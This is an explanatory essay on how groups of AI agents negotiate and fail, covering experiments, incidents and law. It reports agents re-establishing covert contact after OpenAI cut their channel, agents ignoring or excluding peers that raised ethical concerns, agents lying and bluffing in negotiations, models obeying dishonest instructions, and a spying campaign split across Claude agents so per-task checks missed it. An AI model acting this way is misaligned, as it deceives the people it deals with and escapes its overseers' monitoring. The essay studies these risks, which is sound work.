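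Developers need to test many separate groups of agents, because a single run with 100 interacting agents gives one observation of a group, not 100. Even if a developer runs 30 separate groups and none misbehaves, the true rate of misbehavior among groups could still be almost 10%, at the 95% confidence level.

More speculatively, Anderson expects groups that break their rules to have more ambitious goals than single agents, because an agent with a large goal has more reason to recruit others. He calls the evidence mixed, since the agents in the Hugging Face incident pursued only a modest aim. However, they re-established contact after OpenAI cleared their first means of communication without noticing it. A test that ends at the first interruption would miss such persistence.

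### Contrived tests and real deployments

One can object that researchers design these experiments to go wrong. Mediratta and colleagues kept only tasks where simply combining the two solutions fails or neither solution works alone. Anthropic gave its agents conflicting instructions and enough access to lock one another out. In its market experiments, each agent tried to maximise its own profit, and some groups could talk privately.

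The 16% success rate applies only when two agents' tasks conflict, so the results don't show how often agents fail at ordinary work. But conflicts become common in large groups even if they are rare between any two agents. Twenty agents form 190 pairs, so if only 1% of pairs have conflicting tasks, the group can expect about two conflicts at a time.

There is some evidence of conflict and collusion in deployed systems, but its quality varies. Anthropic says it has seen behaviour in real use like that in its conflict experiment, but doesn't give details or say how often. The figures on German petrol stations come from a real market, but the stations' software wasn't built on language models. Separately, Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that hackers had split a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks for different Claude agents. This shows that checking each task on its own can miss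 the harm the tasks do together. Because people directed the campaign, it isn't evidence that agents organise such campaigns themselves.

The Hugging Face incident began in a test but affected a real company. OpenAI had switched off its monitoring for that test and used models with weaker refusals, so the incident is weak evidence of how well normal safeguards would have worked. The agents that joined may also have been looking for ways to cheat already, in which case the group strengthened misbehaviour that had already begun.

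Together, these cases make it hard to dismiss the experiments as artificial, but they don't show how often such failures happen. Incident reports can't show that unless companies also count the groups of agents that worked without trouble.

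## Whom the agent serves, and who answers for it

When Ana's agent bargains with Ben's over the Friday laboratory booking, Ana wants a low price and Ben wants her agent to be honest. Their colleague Carla, who planned to use the laboratory that evening, may lose her place without hearing about the negotiation. Ana's agent owes something to each of them, and these obligations can conflict.

### Advocate, benefactor or mediator

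One answer is that the agent should be a loyal advocate, like a lawyer. It gets the best deal it can for Ana but keeps to rules that protect everyone else. In *AI Loyalty* (2020), Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues argued that designers should make loyalty to the user an explicit goal, modelled on professionals who must put their clients first. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic similarly says that Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side in a negotiation without representing that side's interests.

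According to Realtid, Project Swap notes that American stockbrokers must pass a licensing exam and seek the best available price for a client. It suggests that agents may need similar certification, plus a test of whether an agent has understood its client. That test matters because an agent can faithfully pursue preferences its client doesn't have.

The philosopher David Luban argued in *The Adversary System Excuse* (1983) that the surrounding system can excuse a human lawyer's one-sidedness only if the system itself is good. A court has a judge, rules of evidence and usually a lawyer on each side, but Ben may have a much weaker agent than Ana, or none, and nobody else may ever read the conversation.

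Alternatively, the agent could promote joint welfare. Dafoe and colleagues made this the aim of cooperative AI as a research field, and a utilitarian, who judges actions by the total welfare they produce, would hold each agent to the same standard. This standard gives little guidance on the price of the Friday booking, because any price between Ben's limit of $300 and Ana's of $500 creates the same surplus of $200. To choose a price, the agent must also take a view on who deserves the money.

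Suppose Ana's agent decides that Ben's project is poorer and pays him $480. Ana keeps $20 of the surplus, whereas an even split would have left her $100. She might have agreed to be generous, but her agent gave away $80 of her budget without asking. Ben's agent would also learn to exaggerate how poor his project is, and Ana would probably switch to an agent that bargains harder.

An agent can avoid taking sides by acting as a neutral mediator. The Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues built, plays a similar role in group discussions. Suppose Ana would pay up to $500 and Ben would accept as little as $300. Each could tell the mediator their limit in confidence, and it could set the price halfway between, at $400. But Ana could save $40 by reporting a limit of $420, which would lower the price to $360. If she reports $380 and Ben reports $420, the mediator finds no deal, and they lose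 the whole $200 they could have gained between them.

Better software can't remove this problem. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, when each side's value is private and a trade may or may not be worthwhile, no voluntary arrangement can guarantee every worthwhile trade without outside money. In an example Chatterjee and Samuelson worked out the same year, each side's value is equally likely to lie anywhere from $0 to $100, and the price is halfway between their bids. In one equilibrium, they trade only when the buyer values the item at least $25 more than the seller.

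An advocate is easiest to justify in a private bargain, because Ana and Ben have each chosen what their agent does for them. A mediator fits better when the team needs one shared rule, such as a rule on evening work. Neither arrangement protects Carla unless its rules cover people outside the negotiation.

### Loyalty at an outsider's expense

Agents can overlook outsiders when they divide up a job. Infobae's *Los equipos de agentes de IA logran más resultados que uno solo* (2026) describes a study in which Anthropic and the MATS research programme compared single agents with teams on 12 simulated tasks, ten in business consulting and two in software. On every task, the teams scored higher on the commercial goal and lower on ethics.

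In one task, a bank wanted higher margins from new loans. The single agent refused to target the most profitable customers, recognising that this would be predatory lending, and proposed financial health programmes instead. The team designed a staged campaign aimed at customers in low-income areas. On scales from 0 to 1, the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the team scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

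The researchers attribute the difference to the division of labour. Agents that looked up information or calculated projections concentrated on their own tasks. Some of them ignored emails from agents that raised ethical concerns, or left those agents out of later conversations. The gap was much smaller with Opus 4.5 than with Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4, so its size depends on the model. The result still fits Anderson's warning that agents that are safe individually may not be safe as a group.

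### Withholding, bluffing and lying

Ben's claim to honesty needs a finer distinction, because negotiators rarely tell each other everything. Ana's agent, whose limit is $500, could write any of these:

| Message to Ben | The facts | What the agent is doing |
|---|---|---|
| "I'd rather not discuss our limit." | The limit is $500 | Withholding |
| "We can't go above $380." | The limit is $500 | Bluffing |
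| "Another laboratory has offered us Friday for $350." | The only alternative costs $500 | Lying about a fact |
| "Some laboratories rent for $350 a day." | True, but none of them has the right equipment | Misleading with a truth |

If Ben believes Ana's lie that she can go elsewhere for $350, he may accept $325, the middle of what he thinks is the zone of possible agreement, when he could have had $400. The lie would then move $75 from Ben to Ana without creating any value. If the day had been worth $360 to Ben, he would have refused, and the two of them would have lost a deal worth $140 to them together.

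The American Bar Association's model rule 4.1 forbids lawyers to knowingly make false statements of material fact to others, but it allows some bluffing. According to the official comment, negotiators don't ordinarily treat estimates of value, or statements about what a client would accept, as statements of fact. This defence of bluffing depends on both sides knowing the convention, and Ben may not expect a machine to bluff, especially if its maker advertises it as honest.

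Anthropic's constitution is stricter. Under it, Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it deals with, including by using true statements to create false impressions, though it may decline to reveal information. On a natural reading, Ana's agent could offer $380 and keep quiet about its limit, but it could not send any of the last three messages in the table. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's *Model Spec* treat honesty mainly as a duty to the user, so Ben's position is less clear.

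Negotiating programs can learn to deceive without being instructed to. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained small neural networks to divide objects through dialogue. Some pretended to want an object that was worthless to them, then gave it up as if making a concession.

In *AI-LieDar*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2024) put language models into conversations where telling the truth conflicted with their goal, such as selling a product with a known flaw. They report that every model was truthful less than half of the time. Those models are old, and the researchers deliberately chose scenarios that discouraged honesty. But the Claude models that lied in the vending-machine contest were much newer, so a developer's written rules don't guarantee honesty.

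### Dishonesty by delegation

A principal may also want an agent to be dishonest but not want to ask for it. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues studied this in 13 experiments with more than 8,000 participants, reported in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025). In the main task, people saw the result of a die roll and earned more for reporting a higher number.

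When people reported the die rolls themselves, about 95% were honest. Others had to tell a program what to report. Among those who wrote exact rules, such as what to report after rolling a 1, about 75% were honest. Another group chose a setting between "maximise accuracy" and "maximise profit", so none of them had to spell out a lie. Only 12–16% of this group asked for honest reports.

The researchers also had participants write instructions in ordinary language for either a language model or another person to carry out. Participants didn't consistently ask machines to cheat more than they asked people to, which suggests that giving orders in a vague way matters more than giving them to a machine. In the die task, however, GPT-4 carried out more than nine in ten fully dishonest instructions, while human agents carried out fewer than half.

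Warnings reduced the cheating but usually didn't stop it altogether. The most effective warning was an explicit ban on the particular kind of cheating, placed in the user's own message. General appeals to ethics were less effective. However, a user who wants to cheat is the least likely to add such a ban. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may refuse more often, but the effect of vague goals on people doesn't depend on the model. An instruction like "Get me the best price you can, whatever it takes" resembles the profit setting, and Ana could give it and still sincerely deny having asked her agent to lie to Ben.

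### An agent that persuades its own side

The dangers described so far are to Ben and to outsiders, but an agent that argues well can also steer the person it works for. A June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, reports that AI systems out-persuaded debate champions and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. In an experiment published in *Science* in 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues found that methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

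Those systems were trying to change people's minds, but a working agent may do so just by recommending a method. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this with 50 specialists in causal inference, the statistics of working out what causes what. Each spent about an hour using Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.8, to analyse whether a fictional farming cooperative should expand or end an advice programme.

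The analysis involved four choices, such as how to measure productivity, each with two defensible options. A coin flip decided which option the agent would favour each time. The agent had to argue honestly and give way if the data clearly contradicted it. The specialists didn't know about the coin flips.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Choices that matched the agent's assigned preference (50% by chance) | 86% |
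| Switched sides after the agent disagreed with them | 60% |
| Switched sides after the agent agreed with them | 6% |
| Specialists who repeated the agent's arguments when justifying their choices | 77% |
| Specialists who mentioned the agent in any justification | 15% |

The switching rates in Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* show that the agent also influenced people who already had an opinion. It had less direct influence on the final recommendation. When the agent favoured expansion, 54% of the specialists recommended it, compared with 36% when the agent favoured the alternative, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). In an exploratory analysis, the agent's assigned preferences together predicted 82% of the recommendations, while always guessing the more common one would have been right 61% of the time. The agent probably affected the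 recommendations indirectly, by influencing the methods that produced the numbers behind them.

Both options were reasonable, so following the agent wasn't a mistake in any single case. The problem appears when many people use the same model. If 100 analysts split evenly on a method, readers can see that experts disagree. If all 100 have an agent with the same preference and follow it as often as these specialists did, 86 will make the same choice, and the result will look like a consensus.

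Cornelißen (2026), in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*, notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. The effect on methods is too large for this to explain. A bigger limitation is that nobody in the experiment worked with a human adviser, so it can't show whether people defer more to an agent than to a confident colleague. Eleven other people chose to work without AI. They took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 65 for the 50 who had the agent, and six of the eleven made serious errors, compared with three of the 50. They were also less experienced, which may explain part of the difference.

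Ana's team could ask the agent to make the case for each option before recommending one. That would show the team where a choice exists, although an agent can still present one side better than the other.

### Negotiating norms in preparation

In October 2026, the *Financial Times* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Anthropic was consulting law firms about how lawyers serve a client while respecting a fair outcome. Anthropic declined to comment. 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026) relays what each source said. Two people familiar with Anthropic's thinking described the consultations. One person with knowledge of the work said the company was studying "negotiating norms" for agents whose users want different things, including how often an agent should check in with its user and how wary it should be of other agents. Another person close to the company said it had explored having users sign a document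 confirming the agent's task and the rules it must follow.

Frequent check-ins give Ana control but slow the negotiation. A veto window is one compromise. How wary an agent should be depends on the stakes, as it did when Ana decided which purchases to check. An agent that checks everything wastes money on honest counterparts and may drive them away. The person who spoke to the *Financial Times* said Anthropic wants agents to stay sceptical without becoming excessively suspicious.

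NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?* describes the mandates as digitally signed documents, and Realtid compares them to a power of attorney. A mandate could help Ben's agent confirm that Ana's agent has permission to buy, but if it stated her $500 limit, it would give away her reservation value. Even a service that only answered "within the mandate" or "outside it" would reveal the limit to an agent that asked about $450, $500 and $510 in turn. To keep the limit private, the service would have to check only once, after the agents had agreed on a price.

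A written mandate would also restore some of the awareness that vague delegation removes. If Ana had to tick a box allowing the agent to make false statements about rival offers, she would have to notice what she was asking for.

### Who the deal binds

In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999, settled the basic question of whether two programs can make a contract. Under section 14, electronic agents can form one even if no person was aware of their actions or reviewed the terms. Every state except New York has adopted the Act in some form. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that policy and legal frameworks for models that transact on people's behalf "simply don't exist yet", which is too strong a claim about whether programs can make contracts.

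Ana therefore can't escape a bad deal just by saying she never read it. Section 10 lets a person cancel after making a mistake with someone else's electronic agent, if that agent gave no chance to correct it and the person meets some further conditions. This would help Ben if he typed $30 instead of $300 to Ana's agent, but it doesn't help Ana when her own agent makes the mistake.

The statute was written with simple programs in mind. Its commentary assumes that an electronic agent works within its programming, but recognizes that later ones might act autonomously and leaves courts room to adapt. Courts can't simply apply the rules for human agents, because under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American agency law, a computer program can be neither a principal nor an agent. A human agent who exceeds her authority may have to compensate the people she misled,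 but software has no money of its own.

The Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted in 2024, deals more directly with actions that a system's user did not expect. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, it attributes a system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. But the other party can't rely on an action if it knew, or should have known, that this person could not reasonably have expected it.

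Suppose Ana's agent misplaces a decimal point and offers Ben $4,000 for Friday instead of $400. Ben should realise the offer is a mistake, so under the UNCITRAL rule he couldn't hold Ana to the price. If the agent offers $480 after misreading her limit as $550, nothing looks odd to Ben, and the contract stands. Most costly mistakes by a fluent agent will probably be like the second case. The model law also has no force until a country enacts it.

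### Who pays for a false statement

When an agent misleads someone, the person or company it acts for is the most likely to pay. In the best-known case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ruled against the airline in February 2024. Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother's death. It told him he could claim the discount after buying his ticket, but the airline's policy didn't allow that.

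Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. Air Canada had to pay Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, even though another page of its website gave the correct policy.

The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerns information a company gave a customer rather than a bargain between two agents. Its reasoning would still make it hard for a business to blame its agent for inventing a fact, such as that a used car has new brakes. An individual like Ana is in a different position because she didn't build her agent and can't inspect it, and developers' terms of service often limit what the developers will pay if an agent goes wrong.

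European law fills only part of that gap. The EU's revised product liability directive treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not a purely financial loss such as overpaying for a laboratory. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability.

### Disclosure and human oversight in the EU

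The EU AI Act gives Ben a right to know that he is dealing with a machine. Since August 2, 2026, providers have had to design AI systems that interact directly with people to inform them of this, unless it is obvious. The duty protects only natural persons, not Ben's agent. It also doesn't require Ana's agent to tell Ben whom it works for or whether it may bluff.

The act also requires human oversight, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. An agent that screens job applicants is high-risk, while one that buys a bicycle normally isn't. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force in July 2026 and postponed these duties. According to *The National Law Review*, they now start on December 2, 2027, for stand-alone uses such as recruitment, and on August 2, 2028, for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

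Under article 14, the people in charge must be able to override or stop the system, and to stay aware of people's tendency to rely on it too much. The experiment with the statisticians suggests how hard the second requirement is. They were experts who could reject every suggestion, and 52% of those who answered a closing questionnaire felt that the recommendation was more theirs than the agent's. An auditor who checked only who made the final decision would have found a person in charge every time. Speed adds another difficulty because, as Anthropic points out, current institutions assume that oversight at human speed is enough.

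### Beyond one organisation's reach

Most of these rules start from one system and one company responsible for it. Australia's industry department published a broader analysis in August 2026, which it had commissioned from the Gradient Institute. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, sort deployments by how much common governance the agents share:

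| Tier | Who sets the rules | An example from Ana's work |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation controls every agent | Her team's agents share the laboratory calendar |
| Federated governance | Several organisations agree on rules | Her agent orders through a marketplace that suppliers have joined |
| Open environment | No central authority | Her agent bargains with an unknown agent on the open internet |

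In the first tier, Ana's company can change any agent that misbehaves. In a shared marketplace, it can remove its own agent but not a supplier's. On the open internet, control depends increasingly on public infrastructure and collective action, such as common standards for identifying agents. Reid and colleagues state who could act on each risk and point out risks that no existing organisation can control.

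Their framework helps locate gaps, but they don't recommend policies to close them. They also leave out failures in which a human principal breaks the agreed rules, such as the cheating Köbis and colleagues studied, and don't directly analyse deals between two consumers' agents. In both cases, Ana or Ben would have no compliance department to turn to.

Ana would also have trouble proving that a supplier's agent lied. To recover her money, she would need the messages, the instructions behind them and some way to show that neither had changed since, but the supplier and the developer hold most of that evidence. Carla is in an even weaker position if two agents trade away the evening she was counting on, because she has no contract with either side and nobody has to tell her that a negotiation took place.
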